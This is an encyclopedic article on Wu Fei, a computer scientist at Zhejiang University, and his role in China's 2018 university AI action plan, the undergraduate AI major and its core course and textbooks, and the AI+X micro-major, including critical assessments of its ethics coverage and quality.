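# Wu Fei's role in China's university AI education policy and AI+X programs

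## Wu Fei and the Ministry of Education's 2018 AI plan for universities

Wu Fei (吴飞) is a computer scientist at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, in eastern China. He works on artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular on cross-media computing, which concerns programs that search and reason over text, images, sound and video together. He took a bachelor's degree at Lanzhou University in 1996, a master's at the University of Macau in 1999 and a doctorate at Zhejiang in 2002, according to the biographical notes that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, added to its translation of a notice by China's Ministry of Education (2018). By then he was deputy dean of the computer science school and director of the university's AI institute. He is now dean of the undergraduate school and sits on the State Council degree committee's review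 group for intelligence science and technology, as a team profile, Zhejiang University's *浙江大学跨媒体模型协同计算团队*, records. A file supporting him for a teaching award, Zhejiang University's *浙江大学拟推荐 2021 年度华五教学奖公示材料*, gives his birth date as October 1973 and lists two more national roles: adviser on the project guide for the state's main AI research programme, and chief, from August 2018 to December 2020, of the working group of a Ministry of Education expert body. (A second Wu Fei at the same university, whose page Zhejiang University (2024) also maintains, is a professor of journalism.)

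Wu has worked on national education plans and on the courses and textbooks that put them into practice. Much of this work goes under the label "AI+X", which means teaching that combines AI with another subject, such as law, medicine or agriculture. One form is the micro-major, a short set of courses that students take alongside their degree to earn a certificate. Wu helped launch an AI+X micro-major with colleagues from six universities in April 2021, according to Zhejiang University's *Prof. WU Fei* (2022). Official policy already used the label in 2018.

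### The 2018 action plan

The ministry wrote its university plan to implement the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 20 July 2017 and DigiChina translated into English in *Full Translation* (2017). In the 2017 plan, the State Council made a high-end workforce the top priority of AI development and told pilot universities to open AI schools as soon as possible. Both passages appear in *解读《高等学校人工智能创新行动计划》专集* (2018), a bulletin of official texts and press commentary from North China University of Water Resources and Electric Power. The State Council also wanted an ethical framework for AI and research on its legal, ethical and social problems, according to *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of the Chinese debate.

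The Ministry of Education followed on 2 April 2018 with its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. The plan called for universities to have the basic structure for "new generation" AI research and its related academic disciplines in place by 2020. By 2025 they were to produce original results of international significance, with some of their research and applications at world level. By 2030 they were to be the main force in building the world's leading AI innovation centres and the place where China's AI talent gathers.

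Four principles guide these goals. The first three are that innovation should lead, teaching and research should support each other, and universities should serve the needs of industry and the regions. The fourth is military-civil fusion (军民融合), the state policy of moving technology in both directions between civilian and defence users. The ministry devoted one of the plan's 18 tasks to this principle. Under that task, universities should build AI research bases jointly with the military, and their work should "drive military superiority and information superiority".

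On teaching, the ministry fixed four numbers for 2020:

- 100 majors that combine AI with another subject
- 50 textbooks of world standard, for undergraduates and graduates
- 50 open online courses of national quality
- 50 AI schools, research institutes or interdisciplinary centres

The X could be a great many things. The ministry named mathematics, statistics, physics, biology, psychology, sociology and law, along with the more obvious computing and control engineering. (The English translation muddies the term a little. CSET's translators also wrote "AI + X" for a separate campaign to move university technology into farms, banks, courts and factories. In the Chinese original, *高等学校人工智能创新行动计划* (2018), the ministry called that campaign plain "AI+", and it has no bearing on degrees.)

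The ministry wanted textbooks and online courses to cover the main branches of AI, including machine learning, neural networks, computer vision and language processing, and universities to add AI to their basic computing classes. It also wanted university teachers to take temporary postings in industry, universities and companies to exchange staff regularly, and schoolteachers to take AI courses before and after qualifying. It encouraged universities to use AI to monitor lessons, diagnose students' progress and measure how well teachers teach. These uses later became part of a separate policy, the "AI + Education" Action Plan, which the ministry issued with four other national bodies in 2026.

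The ministry offered more graduate places, a preference for AI in the state's talent schemes, and some help from its science budget, but it attached no sum of money to any target. The four numerical targets also counted only things to set up, so a university could meet them without teaching anybody well. In June 2018 Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warned against a stampede and against universities renaming big-data schools they had only just founded as AI schools. The same bulletin carries both his remarks and those of Jiao Licheng, an AI professor at Xidian University, who had the opposite worry. Jiao argued that the field suffered because it was not a "first-level discipline", the top rank in China's official catalogue of subjects, so its teaching was scattered among other departments and repeated at a low level. In the plan, the ministry promised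 to promote such a discipline but gave no date.

By December 2017, before the plan, 71 universities had already set up 86 sub-disciplines or interdisciplinary subjects in AI, the *People's Daily* reported. Observers abroad saw the plan as part of a competition between states. The Strategist's *China's AI talent 'arms race'* discussed it alongside China's aggressive recruitment of researchers. The plan's passages on first-mover advantage and defence partly support that reading, though most of the plan is ordinary university administration.

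The word "ethics" (伦理) does not appear in the plan, although the State Council had asked for an ethical framework less than nine months earlier. The closest the ministry came was to encourage university think tanks to study the effects of AI on education, the economy, employment, law and national security. It wanted law schools to help build tools for "intelligent conviction and sentencing", but did not say who would be responsible for a wrong result. The plan repeats the general duty of Chinese universities to form their students' character, but that duty applies to every subject.

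The ministry may have meant to leave the matter to others, and the Ministry of Science and Technology did later publish governance principles for AI. But the gap was in teaching, and people in the universities had noticed it. Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University, argued that same June that AI programmes needed courses on the ethics of science and engineering.

### Who drafted it

The ministry released the plan in April 2018 but did not form its expert body until late July, so Wu's post in that body is not evidence that he wrote any of the plan.

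The ministry presented its AI action plan for universities to the press on 8 June 2018 at Zhejiang University, Wu Fei's employer. In an address to journalists, the university's president, Wu Zhaohui, said that Zhejiang had organised some of its academicians and experts to help compile the State Council's 2017 plan and its implementation scheme. He named seven people, including Wu Fei. He also said that the ministry had commissioned the university to help organise the drafting of the 2018 plan, and that three of its professors, Wu Fei, Zhang Jianping and Yin Jianwei, had become expert members of the drafting group. China Education News Network published the address the same day, and North China University of Water Resources and Electric Power reprinted it.

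Wu Zhaohui's claim that Wu Fei sat on the drafting group is probably true. It is specific, it names people who could have contradicted it, and he made it on the day of a ministry event that the official in charge of the plan attended. He was not a neutral source, however, since he made the claim while listing his university's achievements and, as its president, had reason to promote them.

Wu Fei's contribution to the drafting group is unclear. The official in charge was Lei Chaozi, director of the ministry's science and technology department. The Ministry of Education's *MOE holds press conference to present action plan on promoting AI* (2018) reports that Lei described nine months of consultation among more than 30 experts from 26 universities, with advice from senior academicians such as Pan Yunhe, Wu Jianping and Chen Jie. If those experts were the drafting group, Wu Fei was one of more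 than 30 contributors. If the drafting group was a smaller circle within them, he had more influence. Neither Lei nor Wu Zhaohui credited him with any particular clause, so this evidence doesn't establish that the "AI+X" majors or the textbook targets were his idea. His later work fits them closely, but he could have carried them out enthusiastically without having proposed them.

Zhejiang University has since been vaguer, writing in its 2022 profile of Wu that he had "participated in and witnessed" many strategic plans for AI in China. The phrase does not make clear which of them he worked on.

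### The Expert Group

In the plan, the ministry had promised a committee of experts to direct and coordinate the work. On 26 July 2018 it set up the AI Technology Innovation Expert Group, but only to carry out research and give advice and guidance. The ministry's notice did not mention coordinating the plan, and it gave the group no power to approve majors or spend money.

The Expert Group had two parts. One, the Advisory Group, was to advise universities on their policies and plans for training people in AI, for research, and for cooperation with companies. Its chief was Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former president of Zhejiang University who also led the strategic advisory committee for the national AI plan. Fifteen of its 20 members were serving or former university presidents and vice-presidents, including Wu Zhaohui. The other five came from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition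 company iFlytek and Microsoft Research Asia.

Wu Fei was chief of the Working Group, and Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Li Bo of Beihang University were his deputies. Its 14 members all came from universities, and most ran or helped to run a department or laboratory. They included Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine learning researcher and dean of Nanjing University's new AI school; Zhu Wenwu of Tsinghua; Jiao Licheng, who had publicly argued for a first-level discipline; and two specialists in educational technology, Huang Ronghuai and Wu Di. Several people across the Expert Group had defence connections, consistent with the plan's fourth principle. Li Bo, for instance, had belonged to an expert group of the army's armaments department. Judging by CSET's biographies, neither part of the Expert Group included a lawyer or a philosopher.

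The Working Group handled the Advisory Group's routine business and took on special tasks and AI research topics assigned by the ministry. Wu therefore ran something like a secretariat that also did research. Such a post can carry more influence than its title suggests, since the person who prepares the papers for 20 busy presidents and executives often decides what they discuss. It can also be limited to administrative work such as arranging meetings. We can't tell from the notice how much influence Wu had, because the ministry didn't require the Working Group to publish a report or name any specific product.

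Wu owed his position partly to his university. He served under Pan as chief of the Working Group, and he now leads a research team that Pan and a colleague, Zhuang Yueting, built up around 2000, according to Zhejiang University's profile of the team. Wu and Pan have continued to work together. Wu's standing with the ministry is hard to separate from Pan's. The government listened to Pan, a senior academician, and Wu, his younger colleague, did much of the work.

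The Expert Group's term ran from 1 August 2018 to 31 December 2020. The ministry work that Zhejiang University lists for Wu from late 2020 onwards concerns teaching. He led a ministry project on AI courses and textbooks from September 2020 to September 2022, was a main contributor to a textbook project under Pan, and later took charge of a national core course. His seat on the degree committee's review group is closer to policy, but that committee belongs to the State Council.

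### What Wu said about the policy

Wu Fei was not one of the public faces of the plan. The ministry's account of the 8 June press conference does not list him, though it lists Lei, Pan, Wu Zhaohui, You Zheng of Tsinghua, Li Jiandong of Xidian and the ministry's spokeswoman, Xu Mei. He appears as a researcher in Xinhuanet's *高校如何领跑“新一代人工智能”？* (2018), a report from the ministry's press tour of universities that month. He and Yao Yufeng, an eye specialist, were leading a project to diagnose corneal disease from photographs. Yao told the reporters that ordinary doctors working only from the image were right 30 to 60 per cent of the time, and that the system reached 84 per cent. The project was a fair example of combining AI with another subject, but Xinhuanet quoted Yao on it, not Wu. The article comes closest to the idea of AI+X teaching when it quotes Weng Kai, a teacher at Wu's institute,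 who said that the key was how to use AI in every discipline.

In June 2020, while still chief of the Working Group, Wu co-wrote "Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China" in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a survey of the State Council's 2017 plan and of Chinese AI more generally. Many of its authors had taken part in stages of that plan, according to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020), which fits what Wu Zhaohui had said of Wu Fei. The paper describes the plan's aim as turning large bodies of data into structured knowledge that helps people make decisions. It argues that AI will advance only if universities, government and industry work together, and points to 15 open innovation platforms that the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up with companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, as Shi (2020) reported in *First AI paper by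 Chinese experts published in Nature Machine Intelligence*.

The article predicted that China would be the world's top centre of AI innovation by 2030, but named three obstacles: a shortage of top technical talent, an immature AI ecosystem, and unsolved problems of AI ethics. The 2018 action plan had addressed talent at length and the ecosystem in its tasks on platforms and industry, but had not addressed ethics. The addition of ethics may not reflect a change of mind by Wu, because the article was a collective work. An association of young AI scientists organised it and gathered views from many universities and companies, as USTC's *A Panorama of AI in China* explains, and any of the contributors may have raised the subject.

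## The AI major, its core course and its textbooks

Chinese universities choose their undergraduate majors from a Ministry of Education catalogue. A university needs the ministry's approval to offer a major outside the catalogue. For most majors already in it, the university only has to file (备案) an application, and the ministry adds the major to a list it publishes each year.

Universities first needed ministry approval to offer an AI major, but could soon add one by filing. The ministry approved the major at 35 universities in its 2018 round, as Zou (2019) reported in *AI major now available at universities*, and the first students were to start in September 2019. By the next round AI was a filing major, according to a notice from Huaqiao University (HQU), which opened an AI programme that round. Universities across China added 1,672 majors of all kinds by filing in that round and only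 181 by approval. The easier filing route let AI spread well beyond the famous universities. In Guizhou, one of China's poorer provinces, the education department's *2019年度贵州省普通高等学校本科专业备案和审批结果* lists AI at Guizhou University and at a regional teacher-training university, Qiannan Normal University for Nationalities.

The major leads to a four-year engineering degree and belongs to the electronic information group of subjects. On the ministry's application form, a university names the head of the new major and reports its staff, student intake and existing majors. Peking University filled in the form when it applied in March 2021.

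### How many universities teach it

Chen Jingyuan of Zhejiang University's computer science school put the total at 440 universities by December 2022, in slides for a talk called *人工智能及其交叉人才培养* (2023). But Chen's yearly figures, 35 for 2018, 86 for 2019, 130 for 2020 and 95 for 2021, add up to 346. The 2019 figure should be 180, which brings the total to 440. China Daily's *AI now most favored major at universities* (2021) gives 180 for that round, and so does Wang Wansen, who chaired the education committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, in *人工智能类本科专业课程体系建设思路分享* (2021).

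By June 2026, more than 600 universities offered the AI major, according to ministry data cited in *Universities cater to AI study demand* (Zou, 2026). That would be nearly half of China's undergraduate institutions, of which Wang counted 1,258 in 2020. But the figure may not cover the AI major alone. *AI进课堂，如何坚守教育本质？* (Wei Jinjin, 2026) cites a report on AI talent for the same "more than 600", but uses it for universities with "AI-related majors" and adds nearly 800 vocational colleges. Zou's reading is probably right, because it implies an increase of about 160 in the four rounds after 2021, which is plausible for the AI major itself since earlier growth was much faster.

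The number of programmes depends heavily on which majors are counted as AI. Wang counted 345 programmes in AI itself, 191 in intelligence science and technology (an older and very similar major), 681 in data science, 136 in big-data management and 308 in robot engineering. The total is 1,661, almost five times the number for AI alone. (Wang's own total is 1,852 because it counts the 191 twice.) Newspaper reports are confusing because they use "AI-related majors" when giving the figures of 35, 180 and 130 universities, which cover only the AI major itself.

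The fastest growth has since been in other majors. Lin Jing's *2026年拟新增专业热度榜出炉* (2026) reports on a survey of 111 universities that had announced more than 630 new majors by 20 August. AI was still a common choice, but it was not in the top ten, which included embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines) and AI education. Of all the proposals, 36 per cent involved data, digital technology or intelligent systems. Many of these new majors combine AI with a single industry, which is close to what the ministry meant by AI+X in 2018.

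### Wu's design for the major

Wu was working on the content of the major before it had any students. In 2019 he published an article on its curriculum with Yang Yang and He Qinming in the journal *China University Teaching*. Their three-part formula was to clarify what AI consists of, promote its crossing with other subjects, and enable application. He has used it since with small changes. In his 2021 teaching-award file, the first part became "bring out the content" (突出内涵), and in its 2022 profile, Zhejiang University translated that part into English as building solid foundations.

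The content Wu has in mind includes theory as well as programming. In January 2019 he gave a talk on AI and other disciplines, *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展*, at a meeting about research funding. He began with David Hilbert's 1900 question of whether the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, then turned to Kurt Gödel's proof that no sufficiently expressive formal system can be both consistent and complete. Alan Turing's work on what machines can compute came out of the same debate.

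Wu told a reporter for Xinhua's *Chinese colleges start offering AI major for undergraduates* (2019) that AI students would take probability, statistics, optimisation and matrix decomposition as four separate courses, where previously a single course called Advanced Mathematics had covered them all. In machine learning, probability expresses the uncertainty in a program's answer, and statistics estimates the numbers inside a model from data. Optimisation adjusts those numbers step by step to reduce the model's errors. Matrix decomposition breaks a large table of data into simpler tables, so that a program can find patterns in it or store it in less space. A student who covered all four subjects in a few weeks of a general course could use machine learning software but would have trouble seeing why it fails.

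Others defined the subject differently. In *南京大学人工智能本科专业教育培养体系的设计*, Shen Furao of Nanjing University's AI school separated the AI major sharply from intelligence science. In Shen's scheme, AI students learn to build tools that save people mental work, while intelligence science students study natural intelligence through neuroscience and cognitive science and may hope to build a machine with a mind. Shen assigned the ethical problems of research to intelligence science, which would leave them out of AI, the more popular major. Wang thought the difference between the two majors was small enough to ignore and wanted to merge them, keeping "AI" as the name for bachelor's degrees and "intelligence science and technology" for the graduate discipline.

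The government has partly carried out Wang's second suggestion. In 2022 the State Council's degree committee made intelligence science and technology a first-level discipline for graduate study, as Chen notes. Jiao Licheng had asked for a discipline of that rank in 2018. But both undergraduate majors still existed.

Zhou Zhihua, who served in Wu's Working Group and is now a vice-president of Nanjing University, has put more emphasis than Wu on AI itself. At a 2026 forum he argued that AI has a deep core of its own and that applied work in other fields cannot replace research on it, according to a digest by the Jiangsu Association of Higher Education and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Wu would probably agree, since his own formula begins with content. Their work reflects their difference in emphasis, with Zhou focusing on a specialised AI school and Wu on courses that other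 departments and universities can share.

### The 101 Plan and "Introduction to AI"

The largest of these is "Introduction to AI" (人工智能引论), a course in the 101 Plan, a ministry pilot to rebuild the core undergraduate courses in computer science. It was therefore designed for computing students in general, not just those in the AI major.

The plan began in December 2021 on the advice of John Hopcroft, an American computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Its name refers both to the ones and zeros of binary code and to the number that many foreign universities give their beginners' courses. The ministry started with 33 universities that already had special programmes for outstanding computing students, and planned to extend the results to others in stages. Experts and the 33 universities chose 12 courses, including data structures, operating systems, compilers and computer networks. One university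 leads the work on each course, and several others take part. The team divides the course into about 50 knowledge points, writes detailed teaching content for each, and produces one to three main textbooks. Separate groups sit in on classes to see how well the teaching works. Huai Jinpeng, the education minister, told the opening meeting that two years should be enough for the textbooks, although the plan allowed three to five.

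Chen traces AI's place in computing education through the model curricula of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, which listed it as one of many advanced courses in 1968 and 1978. The 101 Plan instead treats AI, like operating systems, as something every computing student should know.

Zhejiang University leads the AI course, and Wu is in charge of it. His team had 40 teachers from 15 universities, including Jiao. Three groups within the team were writing textbooks: one at Zhejiang on the introduction to AI, one at Xi'an Jiaotong University on AI architecture and systems, and one at Xidian on computing models and theory. According to Chen's slides, in May 2023 the course had ten modules and 61 knowledge points, nine of them advanced. Each knowledge point took one class hour.

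| Module | Basic points | Advanced points | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability and Turing machines | 3 | 0 | What machines can compute; the Turing test; history of AI |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 8 | 0 | Logic, networks of linked facts, cause and effect |
| Search and problem solving | 7 | 0 | Finding a route or a good move among many options |
| Machine learning | 7 | 5 | Fitting models to data, grouping data, testing results |
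| Deep learning | 7 | 2 | Neural networks for images and sequences; attention |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0 | Learning by trial and reward |
| Games | 3 | 2 | Nash equilibrium, strategies, the design of rules |
| Ethics and safety | 3 | 0 | Trustworthy AI, explainability, attack and defence |
| Architecture and systems | 3 | 0 | AI chips; training on many machines at once |
| Applications | 4 | 0 | Translation, image recognition, robots, scientific computing |

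The three learning modules take up 28 of the 61 points, or 46 per cent. Fifteen still cover the older approach to AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the machine searches through the possibilities. The outline includes attention, the mechanism large language models depend on, but does not mention those models, although ChatGPT had been out for half a year.

Ethics and safety accounts for three of the outline's 61 points, about 5 per cent, and takes three class hours. The first point is trustworthy AI, the broad idea that a system should be reliable and fair enough for people to depend on it. The second is explainability, which means finding out why a model gave a particular answer. The third is attack and defence, for instance how someone can alter an image slightly so that a program misreads it, and how to prevent that. The second and third are largely technical. A teacher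 could discuss responsibility, employment or military use under the first, but the outline does not require it.

That is still more than the 2018 action plan offered, and "cultivating ethical awareness" is one of the course's four stated aims. It also compares well with what many AI students got elsewhere. Wang looked at the course lists of 12 universities with the AI major. All 12 taught machine learning and natural language, but only three courses had ethics in their titles, so at least nine universities had no such course. Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, which Wang used for comparison, required every AI student to choose one course from a short list on ethics and society. A university may teach ethics inside another course, as Wu's does, and course titles would not show it.

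Wu's course is one of 12 in the 101 Plan for computer science. A later 101 Plan for AI, led by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, covers the whole AI major. The plans are easy to confuse because their names are similar and the later one also includes a course called "Introduction to AI". The university's *Ministry of Education's 101 Plan accomplishments in industrial intelligence released at XJTU* (2025) reports that Zheng's group presented a core curriculum, a training plan and teaching materials in July 2025. It credits Zheng and does not mention Wu.

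### The textbooks

The stated aim in Wu's award file is "textbook, course and practice platform" in one (三位一体). Chen explains that a textbook holds the ideas and the content, students learn them in the course, and a platform for practical exercises (Zhihai, in Zhejiang's case) makes both more effective. Chen also calls textbooks a matter of state authority, a common official phrase in China. In the university's profile of him, Wu has a slightly different emphasis, saying that a textbook should reflect the thinking of the educators who write it.

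Wu's main work on textbooks is the "New Generation AI" series. Higher Education Press, a state publisher, set up the series' editorial board with the strategic advisory committee for the national AI plan. Pan Yunhe, who chaired the Advisory Group, also chairs the board, and Zheng is one of his deputies. Wu is a member and one of two secretaries, alongside Shi Yang of the press. Huang Tiejun, Li Bo and Zhou, all from the Working Group, are also members. People who advised the ministry on AI teaching were therefore also choosing many of the textbooks.

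The number of finished books in the series is hard to establish. The board planned 25 books on theory and 10 on practice. Chen's list has 25 and 11, with authors, but does not separate finished books from promised ones. Peking University's *Zhejiang University's High-level AI Textbook Series* gives the same figures for what the series "has now included", which may only mean that the titles are on the list. In 2021 Wu's award file gave a lower target of about 20 books within three years. Even the full list of 36 would fall short of the ministry's target of 50, though other publishers could supply the rest. Pan's team also took on a separate set of 20 AI textbooks in 2023, and some titles are so similar that it would be easy to count a book twice.

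Two of the 36 titles are about ethics: an introduction to AI ethics by Gu Tianlong of Jinan University, who sits on the board, and *AI Ethics and Safety* by Qin Zhan, Pan Enrong and Ren Kui of Zhejiang University. Another, by Jiang Yugang of Fudan University, covers the security of AI systems. Ethics makes up between 5 and 6 per cent of the titles, about the same share as in Wu's course, where it gets three class hours. A whole book gives a teacher far more material than that.

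Wu wrote the first title on the list, *Introduction to AI: Models and Algorithms*, himself. It came out in May 2020 according to the award file, but in autumn 2019 according to the university's profile of him. According to the profile, it had reached a third edition by 2022 and was widely used to teach undergraduates and graduates.

He has also written for younger readers. His *Preliminary AI* (人工智能初步), a textbook for an elective part of the senior high school information technology course, appeared in December 2019. By 2023, schools were using it throughout Zhejiang and in ten other provinces and municipalities, including Beijing, Guangdong, Yunnan and Gansu. An audiobook for schoolchildren had more than 100,000 plays on the podcast platform Ximalaya by September 2022.

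### The online course

Wu's university textbook has an online course of the same name, which anyone can join. It opened in November 2018, almost a year before the first AI majors arrived, and the ministry later chose it for its first group of national first-class online courses.

Chen lists enrolment for each of the nine terms completed by January 2023. The numbers add up to 143,674, which fits the rounded total of 150,000 that Chen gave while a tenth term was running. The figure of 250,000 on another of Chen's slides includes a second course, on design. The award file's claim of nearly 150,000 in 2021 is harder to explain, because the first seven terms had brought in only about 126,000 people at that point, and the seventh had barely begun.

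The course peaked at 29,191 people in spring 2020, when the pandemic had closed Chinese campuses, and fell to 8,506 by autumn 2022. Many other universities had their own courses by then, so the drop doesn't prove that this one got worse. All these figures count people who signed up. Free online courses usually lose most of their students before the end, and neither Chen nor the award file gives the number who finished.

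### The quality of the new majors

The major grew faster than the supply of people who could teach it. In 2021, Wang listed shortages of senior academics to lead the programmes, ordinary teaching staff, well-planned content and laboratories. Wang argued that the boom came mainly from favourable circumstances and had left the deeper problems unsolved, and judged that progress in combining AI with other subjects was still very shallow. The criticism carries some weight because Wang was responsible for AI education in the field's national association and wanted the major to succeed.

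Some evidence also supports Duan Weiwen's warning about renamed schools. Zou, citing the education research firm MyCOS, reports that universities often form their AI schools by merging existing programmes in computer science, big data and automation. Wang found that the ten most common courses were much the same in the AI major as in intelligence science. This suggests that a good part of the growth came from renaming, though it doesn't prove that universities copied one another's curricula, because any degree in the field has to teach machine learning.

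University presidents have criticised the rush. Fang Fuquan of Capital Normal University called AI a technology, not a science, and feared that it would crowd out mathematics, physics and the humanities. Jin Li of Fudan objected to training students as "finished products" when AI models change every few months. Wu's design for the major partly addresses both objections because it includes probability and optimisation, which go out of date much more slowly than any particular model, though it does less for the humanities.

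Much less is known about what happens to the graduates, the first of whom would have finished in 2023. Zou cites a McKinsey projection that China could be short of up to four million AI professionals by 2030, which suggests they should find work. But Wei cites a study by Peking University and the recruitment company Zhilian, which found that most universities revise their courses slowly and that what students learn lags behind what employers use. Neither gives an employment rate for people with an AI degree. There is also little information on whether universities have closed AI majors. They cancelled 367 majors of all kinds in the 2019 round, but they were adding AI majors at the time.

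The work plan in Wu's 2021 award file comes closest to a reply to critics, though he wrote it to win a prize. He proposed to train teachers three times a year, publish the textbooks, and build exercises with companies so that students would practise on real problems. These measures address the shortage of teachers and the distance from industry. He did not propose a way to measure whether students learned more as a result.

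## The AI+X micro-major for students of other subjects

Wu and colleagues at several universities set up the AI+X micro-major for students, such as those in law or pharmacy, who need some AI for their own subject but have little use for a four-year AI degree. It consists of at least seven short courses, most of them online, and is much smaller than the "AI+X" majors the ministry had asked for in 2018.

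### How the program began

The micro-major grew out of an existing partnership among Zhejiang University, Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), known as the East China Five. They set up a joint teaching centre in 2018. In May 2019, at Zhejiang's suggestion, they also started an alliance of research universities in the Yangtze delta, according to USTC's *AI + X 微专业培养方案* (2021), a copy of the program's rules. Tongji University in Shanghai joined the five for the micro-major.

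A panel of experts reviewed the plan on 1 December 2020, according to Chen. The panel unanimously found it important, new in form and workable, according to Wu's award file. The universities had convened the panel themselves, so its approval is weak evidence of quality. On 16 January 2021 the six universities, Huawei, Baidu and the computer-vision company SenseTime announced the program at a forum in Shanghai. The first 300 students took their courses from April to July, and a second round opened in October.

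According to Zhejiang University's profile of Wu, he launched the program with other computer science teachers from the six universities. The profile doesn't say whose idea it was. In the first term, he taught the introductory course with Li Jiwei and Kuang Kun. The course drew on Wu's open online course. He also helped to organise a series of lectures by leading researchers.

Wu also presented the program to readers abroad in "AI+X Micro-Program Fosters Interdisciplinary Skills in China", an article he wrote with He Qinming and Wu Chao, who both taught in the program. It appeared in November 2021 in a special section on China in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The section's editors, Jin, Shi and Lin, had called for proposals on 10 January, six days before the program's launch. Lin is probably the Lin Dahua listed in the 2021 rules as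 a teacher of SenseTime's course. The article contains no results, although the program's first term had ended by the time it was published.

Its main argument is that AI is interdisciplinary by nature, for two reasons. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, which people in every field will want, so it makes sense to teach AI to pharmacists, for example. The second is that the AI systems of 2021 were good only at tasks someone had defined in advance, and that the next breakthroughs would have to draw on neuroscience, physics, linguistics, psychology and other subjects. That is a reason to teach those subjects to AI researchers, which the micro-major does not do because it does not admit AI students.

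### The 2021 rules

Any undergraduate, master's or doctoral student at the six universities could apply, except those studying AI, computer science or software engineering. Applicants needed some mathematics. The universities planned two intakes a year and recommended that students finish in one year, with a limit of two years.

The courses were small private online courses (SPOCs), which only enrolled students can join, unlike open courses (MOOCs) such as Wu's. A two-credit course ran for up to 12 weeks, with three class hours a week and some live sessions. The teaching was mostly online, but the number of places depended on how many students the universities could seat for examinations and practical training. If too many students applied, each university chose among its own applicants.

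The universities recognised one another's credits, and Wu and his co-authors wrote that students could also count these credits towards their degrees. They also wrote that all six universities signed the certificate, but the rules list only the East China Five as signatories, not Tongji.

A student needed 12 credits:

- 6 foundation credits, from a course on AI or machine learning, a course on programming frameworks, and the lecture series
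- 4 module credits, from two courses in different groups (the six groups were perception and cognition, systems, design, decision-making, cities, and robotics)
- 1 practice credit, from a course that a company taught or helped to teach
- 1 cross-subject credit, from a list of ten courses that included medicine, pharmacy, law, finance and AI ethics

Five introductory programming courses were optional and carried no credit. With these, the program had 41 courses.

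A law student who had never programmed might have started with Python and then chosen these courses:

| Course | Teachers from | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Python Programming | Zhejiang | 0 |
| General Introduction to AI | Zhejiang | 2 |
| AI Programming Frameworks | Zhejiang | 2 |
| Lectures on new research and applications | Several institutions | 2 |
| Natural Language Processing | Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhejiang | 2 |
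| Game Theory | Peking University, Zhejiang, Shanghai University of Finance and Economics | 2 |
| Applications of AI and Deep Learning | Zhejiang, Baidu | 1 |
| AI and Law | Zhejiang | 1 |

Natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, is an obvious choice for someone who works with statutes and judgments. Game theory is in the decision-making group, so it meets the requirement for a second group. If every course runs to the maximum length the rules allow, the 12 credits come to 216 class hours, and about 18 of those would be on law.

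AI and Law was ambitious for an 18-hour course. *Design of Embedded Interdisciplinary Educational Program* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a professor who explained how it worked. Students read published court judgments and looked for places where AI could help. They then restated the problem in abstract terms and tried to solve it by writing a program. A law student who chose this course would have earned the one required cross-subject credit, and could have taken AI ethics only as an extra.

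### Zhihai and the companies

Students did their practical work on Zhihai ("Wise Ocean" in the article by Wu and his co-authors), an online platform that Wu's AI institute at Zhejiang launched on 1 July 2020. Its programming environment, Mo, gives students data, worked examples, existing models and the computing power to train their own. The computing power matters most for students outside computer science, whose departments are less likely to have suitable machines. Ordinary courses at Zhejiang and information technology classes in senior high schools also use Mo.

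In one project, students used linear regression, a way of fitting a straight line to data, to predict how carbon dioxide emissions would affect global warming. In another, they used telephone records to estimate how likely migrant workers were to settle into city communities. Wu told his university that students who find existing algorithms too weak for such problems will look for new ones. The telephone project raises ethical problems, because call records reveal a great deal about people who may never have agreed to the study. A student could have completed the 2021 program without taking an ethics course.

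Wu and his co-authors hoped that Zhihai would develop as MINIX had. MINIX began as a small operating system for teaching, and its developers later turned it into one meant for practical use. Similarly, Zhihai would collect code from students' projects for researchers to build on. It is unclear whether many researchers have done so.

Companies played a large part in the practical teaching. Huawei, SenseTime and Intel each taught a practice course alone, Baidu taught one with Zhejiang, and Dell taught one with Fudan. Every student had to take at least one of these courses. According to Wu and his co-authors, the companies also supplied programming tools, computing power and problems from industry.

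The universities gained equipment and examples they could not easily have produced themselves, and the companies gained students who knew their products. Huawei's course covered its own AI technology, and SenseTime's covered OpenMMLab, a set of vision software. An instructor told Zhang and colleagues that universities needed a neutral platform to teach the principles of AI, so that they weren't just training students for companies' "ecosystem". Mo partly meets that need because it brings several companies' tools together. But the award file also lists promoting a Chinese "ecosystem" of AI technology among Zhihai's aims, so the platform is not neutral between Chinese and foreign suppliers.

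### The 2025 version

Micro-majors had become common by 2025. Shanghai alone had 298 at 33 institutions, according to China Services Info's *Flexible programs build diverse talent pool*. In March, the East China Five relaunched their AI+X micro-major without Tongji, as reported in Zhejiang University's *Top 5 universities in East China unite to launch revolutionary "AI+X" micro-major* (2025). Zhejiang University's *2025 年"AI + X"微专业培养方案* (2025) set out the new rules in May.

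| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 6 | 5 |
| Students | Undergraduates and postgraduates | Undergraduates only |
| Main format | SPOC | MOOC |
| Foundation credits | 6 | 4 |
| Module or core credits | 4 | 6 |
| Practice credits | 1 | 2 |
| Cross-subject credits | 1 | 3 |
| Total credits | 12 | 15 |
| Required ethics credits | 0 | 1, within the foundation |

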